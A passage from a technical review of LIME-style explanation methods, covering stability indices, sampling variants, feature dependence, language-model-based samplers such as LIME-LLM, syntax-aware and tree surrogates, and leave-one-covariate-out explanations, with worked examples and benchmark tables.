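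Binning also makes explanations jump between similar inputs. With four bins, a value of −0.1 gets a coefficient of −3.33 and a value of 0.1 gets +3.33. Garreau and von Luxburg suggest that such jumps may explain earlier reports that LIME's explanations change after tiny changes to the input. Using more bins would make each one narrower, and users can turn binning off.

### Measuring stability

Visani and colleagues propose two indices for repeated LIME runs on the same input, both ranging from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) measures how consistently the runs select the same features. For each pair of runs, it takes the share of selected features that the two runs have in common, then averages over all pairs. If three runs select {a, b, c}, {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}, the shares are 1, 2/3 and 2/3, and the VSI is 78.

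The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) compares the sizes of each feature's coefficients across runs. Every run that selects a feature gives a 95% confidence interval for its coefficient, and the feature's score is the share of pairs of these intervals that overlap. The CSI is the average of these scores over the features.

Visani and colleagues tested the indices on a gradient boosting model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. They first reduced the data to 20 features, because LIME fails with too many. They then ran LIME ten times, with seven features per explanation, on a borrower whom the model had correctly classified as a good payer. The indices were high under one choice of settings, but a poorly chosen bandwidth and ridge penalty gave different explanations from run to run. Calculating the indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop.

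Both indices can overstate stability. Choosing seven features out of 20 at random would give a VSI of 35 on average. The CSI can be high when the coefficients are very noisy, because noise widens the intervals and makes them more likely to overlap. If one run gives a coefficient of 0.2 with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5, and another gives −0.2 with an interval from −0.5 to 0.1, the CSI counts them as stable despite their opposite signs. The spread of the coefficients themselves is therefore worth checking too.

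### Methods that reduce the variation

One way to get the same explanation from repeated runs is to avoid random samples. Visani and colleagues describe DLIME, which does this by using clustering and nearest neighbours to pick existing training records. They warn, however, that it may approximate the classifier badly where there are few training records.

Zhou, Hooker and Wang's *S-LIME* (2021) still samples at random but sets the number of samples during the run. Before adding a feature to the explanation, it tests statistically whether a fresh set of samples would lead to the same choice, and draws more samples if the test is inconclusive. It therefore makes extra queries when two features are nearly tied.

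*BayLIME* (2021), by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, uses Bayesian regression, which combines the samples with a prior estimate of each coefficient. Suppose the prior is 0.3 and counts as much as the samples. Two runs that would give 0.05 and 0.15 from their samples alone then give 0.175 and 0.225. This halves the difference between them, whether or not 0.3 is a good estimate. A prior based on real knowledge of the classifier can improve the explanation, but a bad prior makes the results more consistent and less accurate.

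*GLIME* (2023) draws nearby samples more often and counts all samples equally, whereas LIME draws widely and gives distant samples little weight. How many samples this could save depends on the bandwidth. In LIME's text version, 5,000 weighted samples are equivalent to about 3,300 equally weighted ones at the default bandwidth, but only about 840 at a bandwidth of 0.05.

### Stable explanations can be wrong

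Visani and colleagues acknowledge that a stable explanation may not be close to the model. A program that printed the same seven features for every borrower would have a VSI of 100. The five-bin example is more realistic, since every run treats ten important features as irrelevant. In the "not good" example with equal weights, more samples only make LIME more consistent in reporting that "good" raises the score.

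More samples, S-LIME's test and GLIME's sampling all reduce random variation around the surrogate's limiting coefficients, but they don't correct those coefficients if a linear model is unsuitable. An unstable explanation may still be useful, because several different feature lists can all be accurate, as may have happened with VulDeePecker's tokens.

### A diagnosis for one explanation

A practitioner can find out which of these problems affects an explanation just by querying the classifier. It is best to turn off feature selection first, so that dropped words don't confuse the results. The noise should then be reduced before the bandwidth is changed, because the effect of that change is hard to interpret while the noise is large.

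| Check | Result | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Run LIME ten times with new random seeds | the coefficients agree | sampling noise is small, but the explanation may still be wrong |
| | the coefficients differ | there are too few samples for this input |
| Use four times as many samples | the spread halves | the differences were sampling noise |
| | the spread halves but the ranking still changes | the features are nearly tied, and their order means little |
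| Halve and double the bandwidth | the coefficients stay the same | there is no sign of interaction at these scales |
| | the coefficients change by more than the noise | features probably interact |
| Inspect the weighted R² | it is low | the linear surrogate misses much of the variation |
| | it is high | the fit is good on average, but single coefficients can still mislead |
| Add pairwise terms | the fit improves on new samples | pairs of features interact |
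| | the fit stays poor | the cause is the bins or more complicated interactions |

In tabular data, a low R² is weak evidence of feature interaction, because binning can also lower it. For a linear classifier with the single feature from the bin example, four bins and equal weights give an R² of only 0.06, because the surrogate can't separate any bin from the rest except the third. Adding pairwise terms to the surrogate helps to distinguish the two causes. If the classifier is additive and binning causes the poor fit, these terms don't improve it, but changing the number of bins may change both the fit and the coefficients.

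A pairwise term is the product of two interpretable features, such as "good" times "not". With 5,000 samples, LIME can support the 45 pairs from ten features, but 100 features have 4,950 pairs, nearly one for every sample. Testing only pairs among the features with the largest coefficients is more practical, but it can miss features that matter only together, since they may both have small coefficients. Comparing the fit with and without pairwise terms requires new samples because extra terms always improve the fit on the samples used to estimate them.

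Pairwise terms can also improve a surrogate's fit but still leave much of the variation unexplained. In the earlier example, where any one of five hot readings can trigger a temperature alarm, the linear surrogate has an R² of 0.16 with equally weighted samples. Adding all ten pairs raises it to 0.48, so more than half of the variation comes from combinations of three or more readings.

None of these checks detects statistical dependence, because none compares LIME's samples with real data.

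## Methods that take feature dependence into account

A developer can make LIME account for dependence between features by changing the samples, the pieces that count as features, or the surrogate. LIME's sampling breaks up dependent features, so the samples are the obvious place to start. But a regression can separate the effects of two features only if some samples contain one without the other, so more realistic samples can make an explanation less informative.

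### Two features that always match

In the earlier PDF example, half of the files contain both "stream" and "endstream" and half contain neither. For the classifier that computes 0.1 + 0.8 · stream, LIME finds the right coefficients, 0.8 and 0, because it changes each keyword independently.

Now suppose that every sample is a real file, as in DLIME, which picks existing records instead of altering one. Files with both keywords score 0.9 and files with neither score 0.1. Any two coefficients that add up to 0.8, such as 0.4 and 0.4 or 5 and −4.2, fit these scores perfectly, no matter how many files are sampled.

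The regression's penalty determines how the total weight of 0.8 is split between the two keywords. Ridge regression penalises the sum of squared weights, which is 0.32 for an even split and 0.64 if one keyword gets everything, so it gives each keyword about 0.4. Lasso penalises the sum of absolute weights, which is 0.8 for every split without negative weights, so all these splits are equally good. Lasso software typically returns just one of the keywords, and which one depends on details such as column order.

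Real features seldom match perfectly, and in principle a few mismatched samples are enough to separate their effects. The table shows how many samples a regression needs to estimate a coefficient as precisely as it would with independent features. It assumes each feature is present in half of the samples and that the noise is the same throughout.

| Samples with only one of the two features | Correlation | Samples needed, relative to independent features |
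|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 250 |
| none | 1 | no number is enough |

A sampler can also hide features and fill the gaps to match what is still visible. Each row of the regression then records which keywords LIME kept, not which ones the file contains, so the columns for "stream" and "endstream" differ. If LIME hides only one of the two keywords, the sampler fills it back in to match the other, and the score stays at 0.9. If LIME hides both, the sampler fills in both half the time and neither the other half, and the score averages 0.5. With equal weights, each keyword gets a coefficient of 0.2.

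| How LIME gets its samples | stream | endstream |
|---|---|---|
| changes each keyword independently | 0.8 | 0 |
| uses real files, with ridge | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| uses real files, with lasso | 0.8 or 0 | 0 or 0.8 |
| hides keywords and fills the gaps to match | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last row gives "endstream" as much credit as "stream", although the classifier doesn't use "endstream". The row's values match the classifier's observational (or conditional) Shapley values. These are calculated from expected scores, which Amoukou and Brunel write as E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], where S is the set of revealed features. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2021) develops ways to estimate such values from data.

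No choice of sampler avoids this trade-off. A method can't distinguish this classifier from one that uses only "endstream" unless it queries unrealistic files, and then it has to rely on scores for inputs unlike the training data.

### Paraphrases from a language model

Text is less rigid than PDF syntax, so a generator can often change one word and still produce a normal sentence. *Transparent Neighborhood Approximation for Text Classifier Explanation* (2024) describes an early method of this kind, XSPELLS. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a list of numbers and can decode such a list back into text. XSPELLS draws new lists and decodes them into texts for the explanation. The paper objects that such methods may explain one black box with another, potentially more complicated one.

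Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025) object that LIME's samples contain only words from the original text, may be incoherent, and may not represent all the classes. Their method, LLiMe, generates samples with a large language model. These samples can contain new words, and the generation procedure ensures that they cover every class, which addresses the one-sided neighbourhoods that Warnecke and colleagues found in security classifiers.

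Paraphrasing can bring back the identification problem. Suppose a review calls a film "dull and slow". One paraphrase calls it "a tedious film that drags", and another, written to get a positive score, calls it "a lively film that flies by". "Dull" and "slow" disappear together in both, so a regression can estimate only their combined effect. Mihaila and colleagues make this objection to LLiMe because a paraphrase may change grammar, tone and vocabulary at once.

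LLiMe also returns counterfactuals, which are lists of edits that would do most to change the classifier's decision. Collinearity is not a problem for counterfactuals because a user can check them by making the edits and querying the classifier again. This shows whether the edits together change the decision, but not which of them are necessary.

### Refilling masked words

LIME-LLM, the method that Mihaila and colleagues propose, is designed to avoid the collinearity of free paraphrases. It explains a prediction in four steps:

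1. Choose a set of words to mask.
2. Prompt a language model to fill the masked positions and leave all other words exactly as they are.
3. Get the classifier's score for the new text.
4. After repeating this for 20 different masks, fit a weighted linear surrogate to the scores.

Each mask produces only one text, and each row of the regression records which words the language model had to keep. Each text's weight is the average of its word overlap with the original and its similarity in meaning, which a separate network measures, so there is no bandwidth to set.

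Half of the 20 texts are neutral fills, which should keep the classifier's original label, and half are boundary fills, which should change it. For boundary fills, LIME-LLM is more likely to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, and the language model is instructed not to replace them with synonyms. Without that rule, it might replace "terrible" with "poor", and the label would stay the same.

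Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on BERT classifiers with 50 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2 (film reviews), HateXplain (social media posts labelled for hate and offence) and CoLA (sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not). The table gives the ROC-AUC, the measure of agreement with human annotators described earlier, on which guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
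|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM ranked first on all three datasets. Its reported gains over LIME are 34% on SST-2, 87% on HateXplain and 135% on CoLA. The CoLA gain is so large mostly because LIME scores low there, and the gain over SHAP on the same dataset is 10%.

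### Why LIME scored below chance

Over 30 random seeds, the 95% confidence interval for LIME's score on CoLA was ±0.002, so noise doesn't explain the low score. Mihaila and colleagues suggest that sentences with deleted words provide no signal about grammar, but that wouldn't explain why LIME does worse than guessing.

A reversed sign would fit the results better. All 50 CoLA sentences in the test are unacceptable. By default, LIME's software explains class 1, which in CoLA means "acceptable". A word that makes a sentence ungrammatical should get a negative coefficient for that class, so a ranking from highest to lowest coefficient would put it last.

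The same mistake could explain the other two scores. The HateXplain test leaves out normal posts, and LIME scores below 0.5 there too. SST-2 has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so correct rankings for one half and reversed rankings for the other would give an average score of about 0.5, close to LIME's 0.510.

Mihaila and colleagues don't state which class LIME explained or how they treated negative coefficients, so the reversed sign is only a conjecture. If it is right, reversing LIME's rankings would give it 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores. The unusual bandwidth they report for LIME could also have affected its results, but a bad bandwidth alone is unlikely to reverse a ranking so consistently.

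### What agreement with annotators can show

Even without this doubt, the scores in the table measure plausibility, although Mihaila and colleagues call it fidelity. They also used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, to explain its "valid decision logic". When a classifier is right, its reasons are more likely to be the ones a person would give, so the test leaves out the cases where plausibility and fidelity are most likely to differ.

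The boundary fills can also skew the explanation toward the words that the language model associates with each class. The newsgroup classifier from LIME's original paper relied on "Posting", a word from a message header. A language model asked to turn an atheist post into a Christian one will probably rewrite the religious words and leave the header unchanged. With only 20 samples, LIME-LLM could easily miss the classifier's reliance on "Posting".

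A boundary fill can also make a word seem important when it has no effect on the classifier's score. Suppose a classifier gives "Every scene is good" a positive score of 0.9 and would give the same score without "Every". If LIME-LLM masks "Every" and prompts the language model for a negative review, the result might be "No scene is good", with a score of 0.1. The surrogate would then attribute a large positive effect to "Every", although adding "No" caused the drop. A neutral fill such as "This scene is good" would score 0.9, correctly indicating that "Every" doesn't matter.

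The origin of the reference annotations is also unclear. Mihaila and colleagues write in the main text that they collected human annotations for the SST-2 and CoLA test sentences, but in an appendix they describe two people who checked annotations written by a language model. If the appendix is right, the test may favour LIME-LLM, whose samples also come from a language model.

Changing the language model that LIME-LLM uses changes the results even when the classifier stays the same. On SST-2, LIME-LLM scored 0.681 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.682 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.578 with GPT-4.1. The choice of weights matters less. Mihaila and colleagues conclude that averaging word overlap and similarity in meaning works best, but word overlap alone scored higher than the average on CoLA (0.622), and similarity in meaning alone scored higher on SST-2 (0.697).

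Twenty samples are also very few for a regression. A text of 20 words has 20 coefficients and an intercept, one more unknown than there are samples, so the penalty is again needed to determine the coefficients. Drawing more samples is slow. With Claude, LIME-LLM took about 58 minutes for 150 texts, or 23 seconds each. LLiMe took 11 hours, more than four minutes per text, and produced no valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts. Mihaila and colleagues think safety filters probably blocked the toxic paraphrases, which would make LLiMe a poor choice for explaining toxicity classifiers.

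### Grouping words into larger units

Treating dependent features as one unit avoids the choice between unrealistic samples and arbitrary coefficients. If "stream" and "endstream" form a single feature, LIME gives it a coefficient of 0.8 whether or not the samples could have separated the two keywords. The explanation no longer shows which keyword the classifier uses, but it also doesn't credit either one alone.

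Grouping can also remove a misleading sign. In the "not good" example, LIME with equal weights gave "not" a coefficient of −0.5 and "good" a coefficient of +0.1. Treated as one unit, the phrase gets −0.4, which is its score of 0.1 minus the empty text's 0.5. This equals the sum of the separate coefficients, without falsely implying that "good" raises the score.

Larger units also reduce the number of coefficients. A text with 20 distinct words has about a million possible deletions, but the same text divided into six phrases has only 64, so LIME could query all of them and eliminate sampling noise. He and colleagues applied the same idea to malware by treating whole functions as features instead of single instructions.

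The difficulty is choosing the groups. Mihaila and colleagues cite *PR-LIME* (2025) as an example of masking whole phrases, but note that such methods still delete text. *Improving local interpretable classifier explanations exploiting self-generated semantic features* (Angiulli, Fassetti and Nisticò, 2025) describes S-LIME, which learns semantic features without labelled examples and uses them to create the neighbourhood. An extension of the method explains texts with groups of words. This S-LIME is unrelated to the earlier method of the same name, which tests whether LIME has drawn enough samples.

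Grouping words into phrases can miss related words that are far apart, such as "not" and "good" in "The plot is not, despite what the trailer promised, good". A dependency tree can connect them. It represents a sentence's grammar by attaching each word except the top one to another word, for example "the" to "plot". *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses these trees to restrict which words a Shapley-style method can combine.

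SyntaxShap calculates a word's importance by adding it to various sets of other words and averaging the change in the score. A set may contain words from one level of the tree only if it also contains every word from the levels above. For "the plot is not good", a parser may put "is" at the top, "plot", "not" and "good" on the second level, and "the" on the third. SyntaxShap then adds "not" to five sets instead of the 16 that are possible:

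- no words
- "is"
- "plot is"
- "is good"
- "plot is good"

Only two of these five sets contain "good", so "not" still usually appears without the word it negates. Some parsers use a different convention that puts "good" at the top, with "plot", "is" and "not" below it. Four of the five sets then contain "good". The explanation can therefore change with the grammatical convention, even when the text and model stay the same.

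Amara and colleagues tested SyntaxShap on two language models that predict the next word of a sentence, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, rather than on text classifiers. They kept the half of the words that each method ranked highest and measured the total drop in probability across the model's ten most likely next words. A smaller drop is better. Feature ablation removes one word at a time and uses no grammar. The weighted version of SyntaxShap gives less importance to words lower in the syntax tree.

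| Method | Mistral: Negation | Mistral: Generics | Mistral: ROCStories | GPT-2: Negation | GPT-2: Generics | GPT-2: ROCStories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.574 | 0.711 | 0.657 | 0.501 | 0.572 | 0.578 |
| LIME | 0.577 | 0.689 | 0.660 | 0.555 | 0.590 | 0.591 |
| Feature ablation | 0.594 | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.239 | 0.257 | 0.253 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.499 | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.350 | 0.357 |
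| SyntaxShap, weighted | 0.449 | 0.674 | 0.637 | 0.259 | 0.429 | 0.414 |

SyntaxShap beat LIME in all six comparisons, and LIME did worse than a random ranking in five of them. But these results don't show that the improvement came from using grammar. On GPT-2, feature ablation beat both versions of SyntaxShap on all three datasets. On Mistral, feature ablation was worse than random and SyntaxShap was best, so the value of using the syntax tree seems to depend on the model.

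A dependency tree shows how the words in a sentence relate grammatically, but a classifier may not use those relations. A classifier that only adds up word scores has no interaction between "not" and "good", even if the tree links them. Amara and colleagues also found that faithful explanations don't necessarily match people's expectations about which words matter, which is another reason not to treat LIME-LLM's agreement with annotators as fidelity.

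### Surrogates that can represent interactions

Changing the surrogate addresses interaction rather than statistical dependence. Adding a pairwise term makes the "not good" fit exact, but it changes how users must read the coefficients. In the formula 0.5 + 0.4 · good − 0.2 · not − 0.6 · good · not, "good" has a coefficient of +0.4, but users must add the product's −0.6 to get its effect in the submitted text, −0.2. A display that lists only the separate words would show +0.4 for "good", which would be more misleading than LIME's original +0.1.

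A regression tree avoids this arithmetic by listing the cases. Sokol and Flach's LIMEtree replaces the linear surrogate with one. For "not good", the tree could first split the samples by whether they contain "not" and then by whether they contain "good":

| | "good" kept | "good" deleted |
|---|---|---|
| "not" kept | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| "not" deleted | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The top row shows that deleting "good" from the submitted text raises the score. Sokol and Flach use the tree's structure to answer what-if questions and find counterfactuals. One tree also predicts the scores of several classes, whereas LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class and the user must relate them.

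Trees are especially useful when any one of several features is enough to determine the prediction. In the temperature example, where any of five hot readings triggers an alarm, even a surrogate with every pairwise term failed to explain more than half of the variation. A tree that checks the readings one after another fits perfectly with six leaves (end points). But the readings are interchangeable, so their order in the tree is arbitrary, and a user might wrongly conclude that the top one matters most.

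Sokol and Flach show that LIMEtree's tree can match the classifier perfectly under certain conditions. One way is to give every combination of features its own leaf, but their photograph of a dog, divided into only 11 patches, has 2,048 combinations. A tree that size is too large to read as an explanation, and a smaller one may have to leave out some interactions. Sokol and Flach compared LIMEtree with LIME on image classifiers, so its advantage over LIME on text or malware is untested.

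Some surrogates are non-linear but don't model interactions between features. *Sparse and Faithful Local Explanations with Piecewise Linear Surrogates* introduces PL-LIME for tabular data, which lets each feature's effect vary with its value. This could help with a risk score that rises with income up to a point and then levels off. But PL-LIME models each feature's effect separately, so this flexibility alone can't represent one feature reversing the effect of another.

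A surrogate that can represent interactions also can't recover information that the samples lack. If "stream" and "endstream" always have the same value in the samples, their product has that value too, so a pairwise term adds nothing. A tree would split on one keyword and gain nothing from splitting on the other, so its choice between them is as arbitrary as lasso's. Such surrogates help only if some samples contain one keyword without the other.

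### Explanations based on models that leave features out

Amoukou and Brunel's regional explanations replace LIME's sampling and surrogate altogether. Their method, R-LOCO, measures how much worse predictions become without a feature. It needs only a dataset with the classifier's outputs, not the ability to send new queries:

1. Train one model on all the features, and another without each feature in turn.
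2. For each record, calculate how much accuracy is lost when each feature is missing.
3. Group records that have similar lists of losses.
4. Explain a new record with the average losses of the group it belongs to.

On the test classifier described earlier, where the sign of feature 6 decides which other features matter, R-LOCO identified 97% of the relevant features and LIME identified 53%. On a harder function with several interactions, R-LOCO fell to 67% and LIME to 44%. All the features in these tests were independent, so the results support R-LOCO's treatment of regions but don't show how well it handles dependent features.

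Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO and other methods on two real datasets with dependent features, *Diabetes* and *California*, using boosted decision trees. They set the highest-ranked features to zero and measured how much the error grew. R-LOCO was consistently best on *Diabetes*. On *California*, it was best at finding the top three features, but another regional method was slightly better for the rest. Both datasets are tabular, and setting features to zero may create off-distribution inputs, so these results are weak evidence of how well R-LOCO would work on text or security classifiers.

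R-LOCO also has difficulty with duplicate features. If "stream" and "endstream" always occur together, a model trained without one can use the other and lose no accuracy. R-LOCO therefore gives both keywords an importance of zero, even if together they decide every prediction. Conditional Shapley values instead divide the credit between them. Leaving out both keywords together would reveal their importance, but someone would again have to choose the groups.

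Salih and colleagues describe two methods that start from an explanation method's feature ranking and repeatedly retrain the model. To compute the Normalized Movement Rate, they repeatedly remove the top feature, retrain the model, and measure how much the ranking of the remaining features changes. A low rate means that the ranking is stable despite collinearity. On a dataset of 500 airline passengers and 22 features, the rate for SHAP rankings was 0.445 for a decision tree and between 0.231 and 0.275 for three other models. The Modified Index Position uses the same kind of retraining to reorder the features.

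Such checks can show a developer that several features could receive credit for the same effect. An outside auditor who can only query a malware detector can't retrain it, and when two features match, a model trained to imitate the detector might not rely on the one the detector uses.
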